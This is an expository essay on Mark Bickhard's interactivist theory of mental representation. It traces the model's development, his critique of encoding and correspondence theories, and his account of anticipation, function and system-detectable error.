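# Mark Bickhard's Interactivism: A Model of Mind and Representation

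## The problem of representation and the growth of Bickhard's model, 1980 to 2009

Interactivism is a theory of mind that the psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard has developed since the early 1970s. It offers an answer to the old question of how anything in the natural world can be about something else, and be wrong about it. A belief that a shop is open is about the shop, and it may be false on a public holiday. Events inside a stone have causes and effects, but they aren't true or false of anything.

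A representation, as the term is used here, is a state or activity of an agent that is about something and has a truth value, meaning that it can be true or false of that thing. Its content is the way it represents the world as being, and so what must hold for it to be true. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993), Bickhard describes the content of a representation of a dog as whatever makes it represent a dog rather than something else or nothing at all. Truth and falsity are also normative, which means that whatever has them can be right or wrong and does not merely happen. This normativity is the hard part for naturalism, the view that minds belong to the same natural world as everything else. Fire, chemical affinity and life also looked like exceptions to naturalism until scientists explained them, and Bickhard called content the major task still left.

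His own answer starts from action. To select what to do next, an agent needs some inner readiness for the interactions that its surroundings allow. This readiness is an anticipation, which need not be conscious or put into words. Every anticipation presupposes that the surroundings meet the conditions for the interaction to go as anticipated. Those conditions are its content, and the anticipation is true if they hold and false otherwise. Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, gives the example of opening the fridge for a beer, which nobody can do in the middle of a forest. An agent that was ready to do so there would have a false anticipation.

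### The model from 1973 to 2009

Bickhard's *Vita* (2016) lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics (1966), a master's in statistics (1970) and a doctorate in human development (1973), all from the University of Chicago. He taught educational psychology at the University of Texas at Austin until 1990 and had a private psychotherapy practice for most of those years. He then moved to Lehigh University in Pennsylvania as professor of cognitive robotics and the philosophy of knowledge.

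The first version of the model, in Bickhard's dissertation, *A Model of Developmental and Psychological Processes*, is explicitly mathematical. It uses Moore machines, idealised devices with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves such a machine from one state to another, and each state has its output. Bickhard coupled two of them, so that the output of each became the input of the other, and treated one as the system and the other as its environment. Automata theorists call a machine a recogniser if certain strings of input take it from its starting state to one of a chosen set of final states. In the textbook case the strings are simply given, but in Bickhard's pair the environment generates them by passing through a sequence of its own states. A system that reaches a final state has therefore in effect picked out an environment capable of that sequence. Because the system's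 own outputs push the environment through the sequence, the same run can count as detecting a condition or as bringing one about. Bickhard also chained recognisers together, so that one could test whether conditions were right for the next to begin. He concluded that knowing, in this sense, is "an intrinsic characteristic of any living system".

A coupled machine of this kind sorts environments, which Bickhard later called differentiation, but it represents nothing about them. It ends in one state or another, and neither outcome is a mistake. According to Bickhard's 2016 retrospective, *Cognition, Convention and Communication* (Bickhard, 1980) added the missing element, anticipation. If the outcome of one interaction also indicates which further interactions are possible, that indication is an anticipation, and it can be false. The retrospective describes the 270-page book in only one sentence.

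Language gave Bickhard more trouble. The usual assumption is that words are encodings, signs that stand in for other representations and take their content from them, as three dots stand for "s" in Morse code. In the preface to his 1983 book with D. Michael Richie, *On the Nature of Representation*, Bickhard recalls trying for years to fit language, so conceived, into his model. He ended with a different conception of language and a growing suspicion of encoding itself. He therefore had the model before he found the fault in its rivals, although the 1993 paper reverses that order, first arguing against the encoding view and then introducing the model as the way out.

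The 1983 book is a case study of James Gibson, the psychologist who held that perceivers pick up information about their surroundings directly, by looking and moving about, without using memory or inference to build a picture of the world from sensations. Bickhard and Richie separate Gibson's theory of perception from his metatheory, his general view of what such a theory may contain. They argue that between 1950 and 1979 the theory moved steadily away from encoding and toward perception as interaction, a view Bickhard shares. In his metatheory, Gibson rejected every account on which perceiving involves mental processing. Bickhard and Richie disagree, arguing that his arguments work only against the processing of encodings and that his own mature theory is a theory of mental processing.

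Bickhard says that in the same book he also replaced abstract machines with dynamic systems theory, the mathematics of processes that unfold continuously in time. He made the change because the theory of abstract machines specifies the order of steps but not how long each one takes. An agent that has to catch something before it gets away must also get the timing right.

Bickhard also drew on Jean Piaget and the American pragmatists. Piaget, the Swiss psychologist of child development, explained knowledge by what children can do with things. In *Interactivism*, a 2009 chapter for a Routledge handbook, Bickhard adopts most of Piaget's account of how a child represents a toy block. He says he can do this because he and Piaget both start from action. But as Bickhard and Richie read him, Piaget kept encodings as a separate and irreducible kind of representation alongside action, and so held a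 hybrid view.

In *Interactivism*, his introduction to a 2009 special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Bickhard traces the pragmatist line from Charles Peirce and William James through the psychologist James Mark Baldwin to Piaget. Robert Campbell, a psychologist who has worked with Bickhard since the 1980s, places the idea of system-detectable error, which the agent itself can discover, in Peirce's tradition. *Giving Naturalism a Chance* (Campbell 2014) illustrates the idea with a bacterium that swims toward saccharin as if it were sugar. But Bickhard does not follow James in explaining truth by usefulness. In the 1993 paper, he distinguishes an interaction that fails to run as anticipated from one that runs as anticipated but does not serve the agent's goal. Only the first shows that the anticipation was false.

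That paper also filled a gap in the model's foundations by explaining how functions can exist independently of an observer. Bickhard explains representation by its function, which is what an anticipation contributes to an agent's choice of action. But an observer can assign functions to almost anything, and a function that exists only in the observer's description cannot make a frog right or wrong. Bickhard therefore looked for functions in nature and found the simplest in processes that help maintain the conditions they depend on, as a candle flame maintains the heat it needs to burn. Two years later, in *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science*, Bickhard and Terveen (1995) applied the critique of encoding to both fields and traced many separately discovered problems to one conceptual flaw. Campbell counts the basic conception of interactive representation among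 the oldest parts of the programme, and the emphasis on living organisms over artificial systems among the newer ones.

Several overviews appeared in 2009. The longest, Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, takes up 45 pages of the *Synthese* issue and has three parts: a metaphysics of process, an account of how function and representation emerge, and the consequences for perception, learning and language. "Interactivism: A Manifesto" came out the same year in *New Ideas in Psychology*, a journal that Bickhard had edited since 2005. Bickhard, in *Publications Chronologically*, lists it beside a companion article on the biological foundations of cognitive science. The manifesto presents interactivism as a general framework for the study of mind and not only a theory of representation. Bickhard probably drafted it some seven years before it was published, because a manuscript that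 circulates online cites as "in press" work that appeared in 2002, though he may have revised it later. The *Synthese* article, which he submitted in December 2007, is therefore a safer source for his position at the end of the decade.

### Abandon or extend

Bickhard's model grew into a system without his planning it. He says its early assumptions about process and interaction clashed with theories in neighbouring fields, beginning with theories of language. An account of representation has to connect at some point with an account of language, and his did not connect with any existing one. He could drop the model or extend it to language, and he chose to extend it. The extension then clashed with theories in another neighbouring field. Bickhard still describes the choice in the same terms in *The Whole Person* (2025).

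This history can count for or against the theory. A core idea becomes somewhat more credible when it yields workable accounts of perception, learning and language. But accepting each extension means giving up another established theory, often because that theory conflicts with the core. In *Interactions, Computations, and Experience*, Demetriou, Raftopoulos and Kargopoulos (1999), whose own theory of cognitive development Bickhard had criticised, called his criticism one-sided because it assumed that interactivism was the only proper model of mind. They denied that one had to choose between interactivism and its rivals, and proposed that interactivist, connectionist and computational models each describe different levels or phases of the mind's organisation and development.

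Bickhard can accept part of that. He has never denied that encodings exist, and Bickhard and Richie show how an agent could define them in terms of its own interactions. But he thinks a foundational encoding is incoherent, so he cannot accept encodings as a second foundation alongside interaction. The division between the two fails at the foundational level if he is right, though it may still be useful at higher levels. If he is wrong, there were other choices besides "abandon or extend".

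### Processes against substances

Bickhard also extended the model into metaphysics. He traces the difficulty about minds to the Greek philosopher Parmenides, who argued that change is impossible. For A to become B, Parmenides reasoned, A would have to vanish into nothing and B would have to come out of nothing. But speaking or thinking of something is like pointing at it, and nobody can point at nothing, so there is no nothing for A to vanish into. Empedocles and Democritus replied that something unchanging underlies all change. Empedocles proposed earth, air, fire and water, which mix in different proportions, and Democritus proposed atoms, which change only their arrangement. Bickhard calls any such unchanging base a substance.

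He argues that, in this picture, change always needs an explanation but staying the same does not. The picture also rules out emergence, the appearance of something with properties and powers that its ingredients lacked, because the four elements can mix forever without producing a fifth. And because the base consists only of facts and causes, the philosopher has to put norms and meanings in a separate realm, deny one of the two realms, or reduce one to the other.

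If the world consists of processes, change is normal and persistence needs explaining. A process has its effects because of how it is organised, so organisation is itself a source of causal power, and a new organisation could bring a new power. Bickhard supports the switch to processes with examples from the history of science. Chemists replaced phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, with combustion, and physicists replaced caloric, the supposed substance of heat, with random motion. He also appeals to physics. Point particles would have zero probability of ever hitting one another, so nothing would happen in a world made only of them. If they interact through fields, organisation matters again, because what a field does depends on how it is laid out. In quantum field theory, what people call particles are excitations of fields. These come in whole numbers, but so do the wavelengths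 on a vibrating guitar string, and the guitar's sound is not made of particles.

The physics is stronger evidence against particles than for processes. Bickhard grants in a footnote that rival readings of quantum field theory exist, though he calls the non-particle view the overwhelming consensus. A philosopher could accept that view and still regard the field as an enduring thing that passes through different states. Even if emergence is possible in general, Bickhard still has to show that something normative has emerged, and two well-known arguments are meant to show that nothing normative can.

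### Hume's argument and Kim's

David Hume is the usual source for the claim that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is". He did not spell out the reasoning, so Bickhard takes it from the standard reconstruction:

1. The premises of a valid argument contain only factual terms.
2. Any new term in the conclusion must enter by a definition that rests, directly or through other definitions, on terms in the premises.
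3. A reader can reverse each definition, replacing the defined term with the phrase that defines it.
4. After all the replacements the conclusion contains only factual terms, so it was never more than factual.

Bickhard notes that nothing in this argument is specific to norms. If it works, no conclusion can contain more than a rearrangement of what its premises contain, which is the substance picture in logical form.

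Bickhard attacks the third step by arguing that some definitions are implicit. They fix a term by its relations to other terms and offer no phrase to put in its place. His example is David Hilbert's axioms for geometry, which state how points and lines relate without saying what either is. Whatever satisfies the axioms counts as points and lines. With nothing to substitute, the reversal cannot begin. Logicians can object that, by Beth's theorem, implicit and explicit definition are equally powerful in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Bickhard answers that the equivalence fails in many other logics, and that where it holds it is only extensional, in that the two definitions pick out the same things without having the same meaning.

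That answer is weaker than it looks, because the reversal in step three needs only a phrase that applies to the same things as the defined term. In first-order logic, Beth's theorem guarantees such a phrase whenever the axioms determine what the defined term applies to, given the other terms. The reversal fails for Hilbert's axioms because they leave this open. So Bickhard needs either a richer logic or a definition that does not fully determine what its term applies to, and he does not say which a norm would require.

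Even if the third step fails, this shows only that the argument does not rule out deriving norms from facts. Someone still has to show that they can be derived. The term "line" cannot be replaced in Hilbert's geometry either, yet it is not normative. A defender of Hume can also question the implicit definition itself. If it relates a normative term to factual ones, it needs its own justification before it can serve as a premise. Bickhard claims only that "this barrier, at least" is gone, and the positive case for deriving norms from facts has to come from his account of function.

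The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued against emergent causes in general. He considered a supposed higher-level phenomenon that depends on an arrangement of particles. If the particles already produce all its effects, the phenomenon adds nothing. If it produces effects of its own, then physical causes at the lowest level are not sufficient for physical events, which few naturalists will accept. Bickhard replies that Kim has assumed his conclusion, because organisation is merely the background to the real causes only if particles already have all the causal power. If the lowest level consists of organised processes instead, organisation has causal power there, and no principle prevents it from having causal power at higher levels.

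The reply removes Kim's picture of particles but does not resolve his dilemma. One can restate it with "lowest-level processes, organised as they are" in place of "particles", and ask what the higher organisation adds to them. In the 1993 paper, Bickhard uses an example from the psychologist Donald Campbell. The soldiers of some termite species have jaws so large that other termites have to feed them. To explain why the proteins in those jaws are arranged as they are, a biologist must refer to the colony, its defence and the history of selection. This is a good argument for including the colony in the explanation, but Kim could accept it and still hold that every protein got where it is by physical steps, each with a sufficient physical cause.

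## Encoding: why Bickhard denies that it is the basic form of representation

Bickhard's replies to Hume and Kim allow something normative to emerge from natural processes, but most naturalistic theories of representation don't appeal to such emergence. They explain representation as a correspondence, or regular link, between a state inside an agent and something outside it. The link may be causal or lawful, or it may be a covariation or a shared structure. Bickhard thinks that all such theories treat representations as encodings, an assumption he calls encodingism. He accepts that encodings exist but denies that they can be the basic form of representation.

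### Morse code and neutrinos

Morse code uses three dots for the letter "s" because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters. Computers use bit patterns for a similar reason, since a machine can handle and store them far more efficiently than ink on paper. In both cases the form changes and the content stays the same. Bickhard (1998) argues in *Whither Representation?* that the dots get their content from a definition, which worked only because "s" already had content for the people who learned the code. They had to know the dot patterns, the letters and which pattern went with which letter.

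The point also applies to encodings that rest on natural law rather than convention. Physicists use detectors deep in mines to count neutrinos, particles that fusion in the sun releases. The count varies with the fusion by natural law. A physicist can learn from it what is happening in the sun, but only because she already has some idea of neutrino counts, fusion and the connection between them. A miner who has never heard of neutrinos or fusion could not learn this from the number on the display. Bickhard grants that encodings bring new knowledge, which is why people build neutrino detectors, but he thinks they cannot bring new content. The physicist may find out from the count that there is less fusion than she expected, but she could not get the idea of fusion from it.

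### The incoherence argument

In 1993 Bickhard called the standard approach to representation "at root, logically incoherent". Bickhard, in *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, gives an argument for this that runs roughly as follows:

1. An encoding stands in for another representation and borrows its content.
2. That other representation may be an encoding too, but the borrowing can pass through only finitely many steps. Some representation at the bottom must have content that it did not borrow.
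3. Suppose the bottom representation, X, is also an encoding. It has nothing else to borrow from, so it can draw only on itself.
4. All that anyone can then say about its content is that X represents whatever X represents. This supplies no content, so X is not an encoding after all.
5. If all representations were encodings, there would therefore be no representations. But there are some, so not all of them are encodings.

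A critic cannot escape the second step by letting representations define one another in a circle, as the words in a dictionary do, because nobody could learn a language from a dictionary without already knowing some of its words. The argument works against representations that stand in for others.

Bickhard's opponents think a brain state that responds to cows gets its content directly from its correspondence with cows, not by standing in for another representation. Bickhard therefore has to show that such correspondences are stand-ins too. He points out that every lawful process in nature produces correspondences and that hardly any of them represent anything. He says a correspondence becomes an encoding when somebody knows about it. A symbol on a map represents a church for a reader who knows that it does, and it gets its content from that reader's idea of a church. If every correspondence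 works like the map symbol, the same argument refutes correspondence theories.

He applies the point to connectionist networks, which consist of many simple connected units. After training, such a network's patterns of activity correspond to kinds of input, but only the designer or user knows of the correspondence. He makes the same point about the signals that neuroscientists describe as coding for lines or sounds. Mirski and Bickhard (2019), commenting on Romain Brette's criticism of the coding metaphor in neuroscience, call encodingism "pernicious in any model of cognition that adopts it". But Bickhard does not object when biologists write that genes encode proteins, because he takes them to be speaking metaphorically about control, not representation.

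Jerry Fodor, the philosopher whose theories Bickhard criticises most often, agreed that there was this gap. Bickhard quotes his 1987 remark that "we haven't got a ghost of a Naturalistic theory" of encoding. Fodor took this as a reason to look for such a theory, but Bickhard thinks there is none to find.

### Tables, copies and the Big Bang

Another of Bickhard's arguments against correspondence theories starts from the number of correspondences. When someone looks at a table, the activity in her retina is causally linked to the table, but also to the light entering her eye, the quantum activity in the table's surface, the table a minute ago, the trees that supplied the wood and the fusion in the sun that fed those trees. The chain continues back to the Big Bang. A theorist therefore has to add something that makes the table, and not the sun, the thing represented. Bickhard acknowledges that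 philosophers have proposed such additions, but he objects that these philosophers all adopt the standpoint of an observer who can see both the organism and its surroundings.

The argument shows that correspondence is not sufficient for representation. This result is modest because, as Bickhard notes, the standard view is that correspondence is necessary but needs further criteria. The objection about observers goes further, but a theorist can answer it. If some fact about the organism, such as what the retinal activity helps it to do, singles out the table, then no observer is needed to select it.

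Bickhard also borrows Piaget's argument that if our representations were copies of the world, we would have to know the world already to make them. This is convincing for a portrait painter but less so for a camera, which copies a face without knowing anything. Bickhard can reply that the photograph represents nothing to the camera and becomes a representation only when a person looks at it. But that reply again assumes that a correspondence is a representation only for someone who knows about it.

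Bickhard's argument from emergence is more distinctive. There was no representation at the Big Bang and there is some now, so representation must have arisen from things that were not representations. Any theory that makes this impossible must be false. Bickhard uses this point against Fodor's thesis that all basic concepts are innate. Fodor noticed that existing theories described learning as testing hypotheses. To test the hypothesis that a new word applies to round red things, a learner must already be able to represent roundness and redness. Fodor concluded that learning can only combine existing content, so the basic concepts must be present from birth.

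Bickhard asks of this content, "from where did evolution get it?" If content always has to come from earlier content, evolution could not have produced it either. If evolution did produce it from something else, then some natural process can do so, and Fodor gave no reason why a brain could not. Bickhard quotes a 1980 comment in which Fodor himself was inclined to think that "the argument has to be wrong" and that there must be some kind of learning quite unlike any that people had imagined.

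Bickhard's question is a strong objection to innateness as an account of where content ultimately comes from. It is a weaker objection to correspondence theories, whose defenders can say that content emerged when organisms first had states with the right links to their surroundings. Bickhard would reply that such links provide no content, but that reply depends on his claim that only a known correspondence represents.

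### The problem of error

An agent in a field at night may have a true representation of a cow, a false one, or none at all. A simple correspondence theory cannot account for the false one, because on that theory the representation exists only when the correspondence with a cow holds, and whenever the correspondence holds, the representation is true.

Bickhard also makes the stronger demand that a theory allow for system-detectable error, which the agent itself can discover, if only sometimes and fallibly. If only an observer who knew what the agent's states represent and could see what is really there could detect the error, the observer's own representations would also have to be capable of truth and falsity, and the theory would not have explained those.

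Sceptics about knowledge have long argued that people cannot detect errors in their own representations, because they would have to step outside themselves to compare those representations with the world. Bickhard thinks philosophers have too often set this problem aside as unsolvable. Agents plainly use their errors to guide what they do and learn from them, which they could not do without detecting them, so something in the sceptics' argument must be wrong. Bickhard locates the fault in the assumption that we know the world through encodings. An agent with only encodings could check them only against other encodings, whereas an agent that anticipates how an interaction will go can find out that it went differently.

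Bielecka and Miłkowski give Bickhard some support on learning. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, they argue that misrepresentation is necessary for learning from mistakes, and conclude that fallible rational agents must have mental representations. But *Error detection is not necessary for representation*, an article in *Mind & Language*, criticises the condition that a state represents something for a system only if that system can detect errors in it. The article calls this condition unmotivated and too strong, because it excludes representations that theorists have proposed to explain visual illusions. Two equal lines may look unequal even to a person who has just measured them. If her visual system cannot detect the error, the condition implies that the system never represented the lines.

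Bickhard could answer that the person as a whole did discover the mistake, with a ruler. Still, his argument from learning does not establish the condition that the article attacks, that every representation must be open to checking by the system that has it. It shows only that creatures that learn must be able to detect some of their errors. This does support the weaker requirement that Bickhard usually states, that no theory may make such detection impossible.

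Other theories may be able to meet the weaker requirement. *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* defends a teleosemantic theory, one that explains content by biological function, in which a system detects errors by checking whether its representations cohere. If one representation places a cup within reach and another places it out of reach, at least one is false, and the system could detect the conflict without independent access to the cup. Bickhard objects that checking encodings against encodings gives no ground for thinking any of them accurate. That is true, but his own standard requires only occasional, fallible detection. He has a stronger objection, which is that a coherence check presupposes that the internal signals have content, so it cannot explain why their conflict is a disagreement about a cup and not just a mismatch between signals.

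### Fodor's cow and Cummins's car

Fodor tried to make room for false representations within a correspondence theory. In his example, a horse on a dark night triggers someone's cow representation. Since both cows and horses can trigger it, the theory has to explain why it means "cow" and not "cow or horse on a dark night". Fodor answered that the horse link depends on the cow link. Horses would not trigger the representation if cows did not, but cows would still trigger it if horses never did. Because of this asymmetric dependence, the horse case counts as an error.

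Bickhard offers a counterexample from chemistry. Some poison molecules mimic a neurotransmitter, a substance that carries signals between nerve cells, and dock on the same receptor. The poison can dock, he says, only because the neurotransmitter can, but the neurotransmitter would dock even if the poison did not exist. This dependence is asymmetric, as it is with the cow and the horse. Yet when the poison docks, the receptor malfunctions without misrepresenting the poison as a neurotransmitter.

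The counterexample is open to question. Both molecules dock because of the receptor's shape, and a chemist might be able to alter that shape so that the poison still fitted and the neurotransmitter did not. In that case the poison's docking would not depend on the neurotransmitter's in the way Fodor needs. Fodor also had other criteria for representation, and a defender could say that asymmetric dependence only explains how something that already represents can be false. That would answer the counterexample, but the defender would still have to explain what makes a state a representation.

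Bickhard's other objection, which does not depend on the receptor, is that no organism has access to the facts on which content depends in Fodor's theory. These are facts about what would trigger a representation in a great many possible situations. Even an organism with access to them would have to compare the representation's content with what was in front of it, which would require another representation of the same animal.

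The philosopher Robert Cummins approached error differently in a 1996 book. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, describes the book as an attempt to explain what cognitive error is and why mentioning representations helps to explain behaviour. Cummins held that a structure represents whatever shares its structure. He distinguished this content from the target, which is what the agent is using the representation to represent on a given occasion. For example, a map of Paris has the structure of Paris, but someone may be using it to get around Rome. Content and target can therefore differ, which provides the missing third case.

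Cummins illustrated the theory with a toy car that takes a slotted card. As the card moves into the car, a peg follows the groove and turns the front wheels. If the groove has the same shape as the route through a maze, the car gets through. Bickhard objects that the card does not have this structure on its own. A car that responded to changes in magnetisation along the groove would generally detect a different structure in the same card. He also asks what makes the route through the maze the target. If the aim were to hit a wall at a certain spot, the same card would be wrong, and nothing in the card or the car determines which aim is right.

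The objection about the peg is much weaker if the card and its reader belong to one system, because the system's construction then determines which structure counts. Bickhard allows that this version raises interesting issues. His question about the target is harder to avoid. A target is something a representation ought to fit, so Cummins explains error only by relying on a norm he has not explained. A defender could add an account of how targets arise, perhaps from biological function, but the normativity would then have to come from that account.

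### Does content need an interpreter?

Most of these arguments rest on the claim that a correspondence represents only for someone who knows about it. One reply is that a correspondence might make a state a representation even if the organism knows nothing about it. A burn is a sunburn if the sun caused it, even if the person was asleep at the time. In the same way, a state might be about cows because of its link with cows. Morse code needs people who know the code because they have to read it, but a brain state can affect what the animal does without anyone reading it. On this view there is no interpreter, so no regress can start.

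Bickhard distinguishes internal from external relations. A relation is internal if a thing could not be what it is without it. An arc, for example, could not be the arc of a particular circle without a certain relation to that circle's centre. A relation is external if the thing could be the same without it, and causation is the standard example. Neither term refers to what is inside or outside the body. Bickhard argues that if a state is only externally related to its content, nothing about the state requires that content, or any content. An interpreter has to supply the content and understand what it is, so the interpreter needs representations of its own. If their content is external too, they need another interpreter, and so on without end.

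Making the relation internal stops this regress, but Bickhard is aware of a historical problem with internal relations. Idealists such as F. H. Bradley held that a representation is internally related to the thing it represents, so that a change in one would mean a change in the other. Bertrand Russell found this unacceptable and relied on external relations as far as he could. Bickhard avoids the problem by distinguishing the representation, its content and the thing represented. Only the relation between a representation and its content is internal, so the thing represented can fail to fit the content. In his model, an anticipation could not be the anticipation it is without presupposing the conditions for its success.

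However, the regress does not follow from external relations alone. The sun's role in a sunburn is external to the state of the skin, but nobody has to add or understand it. Bickhard shows why someone must know the correspondence in the case of Morse code and neutrino counts, but he assumes the same of brain states. A correspondence theorist could even use his terms and define a cow representation as a state with the right link to cows. Without that link, the state would not be a cow representation, just as a burn that the sun didn't cause would not be a sunburn.

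Bickhard has another argument, which does not assume an interpreter. He argues that a symbol has content only because a system uses it in a certain way, and that no symbol can determine its own use. If he is right, correspondence alone is never enough to give a symbol content. But the argument does not rule out a theory that combines correspondence with use, and the use could be purely mechanical.

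To exclude such a theory, Bickhard has to rely on his demand that the organism have access to its own content. The skin would hurt in the same way if a lamp had caused the burn. If a state's link with cows likewise makes no difference inside the animal, the animal cannot use that link to discover that it has mistaken a horse for a cow. It might still notice that something is wrong, for instance when the supposed cow gives no milk, and change its behaviour. A correspondence theorist can say that learning requires no more than this. Bickhard needs to show that the failed expectation of milk bears on the content of the animal's representation and not merely on the success of its action.

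## Anticipation: how content, truth and error arise

An animal that mistakes a horse for a cow may expect milk and get none. In Bickhard's model, such expectations are the most basic kind of representation, so their failure bears directly on content. But he still has to explain why a failed expectation is wrong rather than merely followed by something else. He bases his explanation on the way some natural processes keep going.

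### Flames, bacteria and functions

An atom can last for billions of years without help, because only a large enough input of energy will break it up, whereas a flame lasts only while energy and matter flow through it and goes out in a sealed jar. Physicists call processes like the flame far from thermodynamic equilibrium. Some of them depend entirely on outside help, like a chemical bath that needs electric pumps to keep feeding it. But Bickhard points out that a candle flame helps to keep itself going. Its heat melts the wax, vaporises it in the wick and keeps the vapour hot enough to burn. The heat also creates a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries off waste gases. The flame is therefore a self-maintaining process, but it can't switch to doing something else when the wax runs out.

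In an example Bickhard takes from Donald Campbell, a bacterium keeps swimming while it is heading toward more sugar and tumbles for a moment when it is heading toward less. It therefore helps to maintain itself and changes how it does so as conditions change. To do this, Bickhard writes in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, an organism must differentiate the conditions, have at least two ways of contributing to its own survival, and switch between them appropriately. The mechanism that does the switching must also change much more slowly than the activities it controls.

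Bickhard holds that a part or activity serves a function for a system if it helps the system maintain itself. Functions are therefore relative to a system, as he notes in *Function, Anticipation, Representation*. A parasite's heart, for example, serves a function for the parasite but not for its host.

A kidney that has stopped working serves no function, yet it is still supposed to filter blood. Bickhard's explanation is that other organs can work only if something in the kidney's position filters the blood, so their activity presupposes that something does. This presupposition gives the kidney its function, even when the kidney isn't serving it.

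This is the positive account of norms that Bickhard still needed to give after his reply to Hume. Allen and Bickhard (2011), in *Normativity*, write that any self-maintaining system, even a candle flame, has "a normative stake" in continuing to exist. A critic can reply that the account shows only that a flame needs oxygen if it is to go on burning, not that it has gone wrong when it goes out. Bickhard himself says that stability is not normative and that contributions to stability are normative only relative to it. He has identified a real, observer-independent difference between flames and atoms, but it gives him a norm only in a thin sense, in which going wrong means failing to do what the system's survival depends on.

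### What an activity presupposes

Swimming forward feeds the bacterium only if there is more sugar ahead. Its swimming therefore presupposes that there is, just as the other organs presuppose a working kidney, though here the condition lies outside the body. When the bacterium starts to swim, it in effect treats its surroundings as a place where swimming will work, and it needs no thoughts to do so. The conditions that its activity presupposes are its implicit content, which is true if they hold and false if they don't.

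The content is implicit because the organism contains no list of these conditions. Bickhard adds that a complete list would be endless. For example, it would have to include that the water is not about to boil and that nothing is about to eat the bacterium.

It is debatable whether a bacterium represents anything. In the *Synthese* article, Bickhard counts even an activity simply triggered by a detected condition as a minimal form of representing. Allen and Bickhard discuss the bacterium only in terms of function and introduce truth and falsity with the frog. Bielecka and Miłkowski think that simple tracking, such as following a chemical gradient, can succeed or fail without any representation. The frog is a clearer case because it has to choose. It may have two flies and a worm within reach while a hawk's shadow gives it a reason to jump into the water. It can't choose among these interactions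 without some readiness for each.

### Contact and content

Suppose a frog's visual system interacts with the surroundings and ends in one of two internal states, A or B. Which state it ends in depends partly on how the frog is organised and partly on what is in front of it, so the two states sort environments into those that produce A and those that produce B. This sorting is called differentiation. Through evolution or learning, A has come to make the frog ready to flick its tongue in a certain direction and eat. This readiness is an anticipation. It is about the present situation because it presupposes that flicking and eating will work here, and it is false if they won't.

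On its own, A represents nothing. An A-type environment is any environment that produces A, so once A has occurred, the frog cannot be wrong about being in one, only about what it is ready to do next.

Bickhard calls the differentiation "contact" and distinguishes it from content. The frog needs contact, because without it the readiness to flick would be appropriate only by chance. To survive, it also needs most A-type environments to contain a fly in the right place, but it doesn't have to represent this fact about its world. According to Bickhard, the frog represents only that it is in a certain kind of "tongue-flicking and eating situation". He thinks correspondence theorists confuse contact with content. Because A is a response to flies, they conclude that A represents a fly.

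### The fly, the miss and the pellet

Anything small, dark and moving might produce A. Suppose the frog then flicks its tongue, with one of three results. Bickhard's texts contain two tests of whether the frog's anticipation was true, and they give different answers for the pellet.

| What happens | Does the interaction go as anticipated? | Does it help to maintain the frog? | Can the frog tell? |
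|---|---|---|---|
| The frog catches and eats a fly | Yes, so the anticipation is true | Yes, so it is true | Yes, the flick succeeds |
| The tongue comes back empty | No, so it is false | No, so it is false | Yes, the flick fails |
| The frog swallows a worthless pellet | Yes, if the anticipation ends with swallowing, so it is true | No, so it is false | Probably not |

Bickhard gives both tests within a few paragraphs of the *Synthese* article. He first says that activities are true to their nature when they contribute to the organism's self-maintenance and false when they do not. He then says that anticipations are false if the interaction does not proceed as anticipated. The two tests also give different results for Robert Campbell's example of a bacterium in a saccharin gradient, which swims without interruption but gets no food. Its anticipation is false by the self-maintenance test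 but true by the second test, unless the bacterium was also ready for some effect of feeding.

Under the self-maintenance test, the frog and the bacterium can be mistaken, as most people would say they are. But the test brings truth close to usefulness, which Bickhard rejected in 1993. It also means a biologist could know of the frog's error when the frog cannot discover it, and Bickhard criticises other theories for relying on an observer in this way.

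The other test fits better with the 1993 paper and with his demand for system-detectable error. Self-maintenance can still explain why truth matters, since an organism that anticipates correctly will usually choose better actions. The drawback is that the frog with the pellet has made no mistake, because it was ready to flick and swallow and did both.

That verdict depends on how far the frog's anticipation extends. If the frog also anticipates its hunger fading, the pellet will eventually falsify that anticipation, though the frog may be unable to connect its hunger with the pellet. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, also explain error by what activities presuppose. They require goal-directed behaviour to end in a way that fits the goal, with the agent registering success and moving on, persisting, or giving up. A frog that swallows a pellet and turns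 to the next target has ended the episode as it would after a fly, which suggests that its anticipation went no further than swallowing.

Bickhard requires only that error detection be possible, fallibly and occasionally, so an undetected error is not in itself a problem for him. A frog that is ready to flick at two targets and chooses one may never learn that its anticipation about the other was false. The pellet is a harder case if the self-maintenance test is right and the frog can never register the error. The frog could still detect a miss, but a whole class of its errors would be undetectable.

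Bielecka and Miłkowski discuss this difficulty in their preprint on representation and rationality. They report that Bickhard required any naturalistic theory to account for error detection, and they cite Fodor's remark that frogs cannot tell flies from "bee-bees", or small shot. If Fodor is right, they say, frogs may be unable to detect errors about what they snap at. This seems right when a frog catches shot instead of a fly, but it is too broad, because a frog can detect a miss when its tongue comes back empty.

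### Five requirements

Bickhard derives four further requirements from the demand for system-detectable error. To discover an error, an agent must have access to the content of its representation and be able to compare it with whatever it represents. Because borrowed content has to come from somewhere, some representations must be internally related to their content. A process that creates such a representation also creates its content, so new content can emerge. Bickhard claims that no standard theory meets any of the five requirements and that his own meets them all:

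1. *System-detectable error.* An interaction can depart from the course that the agent was ready for, and this departure affects the agent itself.
2. *Accessible content.* The readiness is part of how the agent functions, so the agent can use it.
3. *Something to compare it with.* The agent anticipates how its own internal processes will go, and it can compare this with how they do go without stepping outside itself.
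4. *Internally related content.* No agent of the same kind could engage in the same activity without presupposing the same conditions.
5. *Emergence.* A system like the bacterium can arise without any earlier representations, but once it exists its activities have presuppositions that can be true or false.

The second and fourth claims seem to be about different things. The frog has access to its readiness and to the course of its own processes. But its content consists of conditions in the surroundings, and the frog cannot inspect this content because it is implicit. If its tongue comes back empty, the frog can detect that the flick failed, but not which condition was missing.

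Allen and Bickhard distinguish success and failure, which concern the anticipated interaction, from truth and falsity, which concern the environment. The frog gets feedback about success and failure. This feedback is evidence about truth, which may be all that learning requires. But a rival theorist can ask for the same concession. If the frog doesn't have to inspect the conditions that make its anticipation true, it's unclear why an organism with a correspondence-based representation should have to inspect the facts that give that representation its content.

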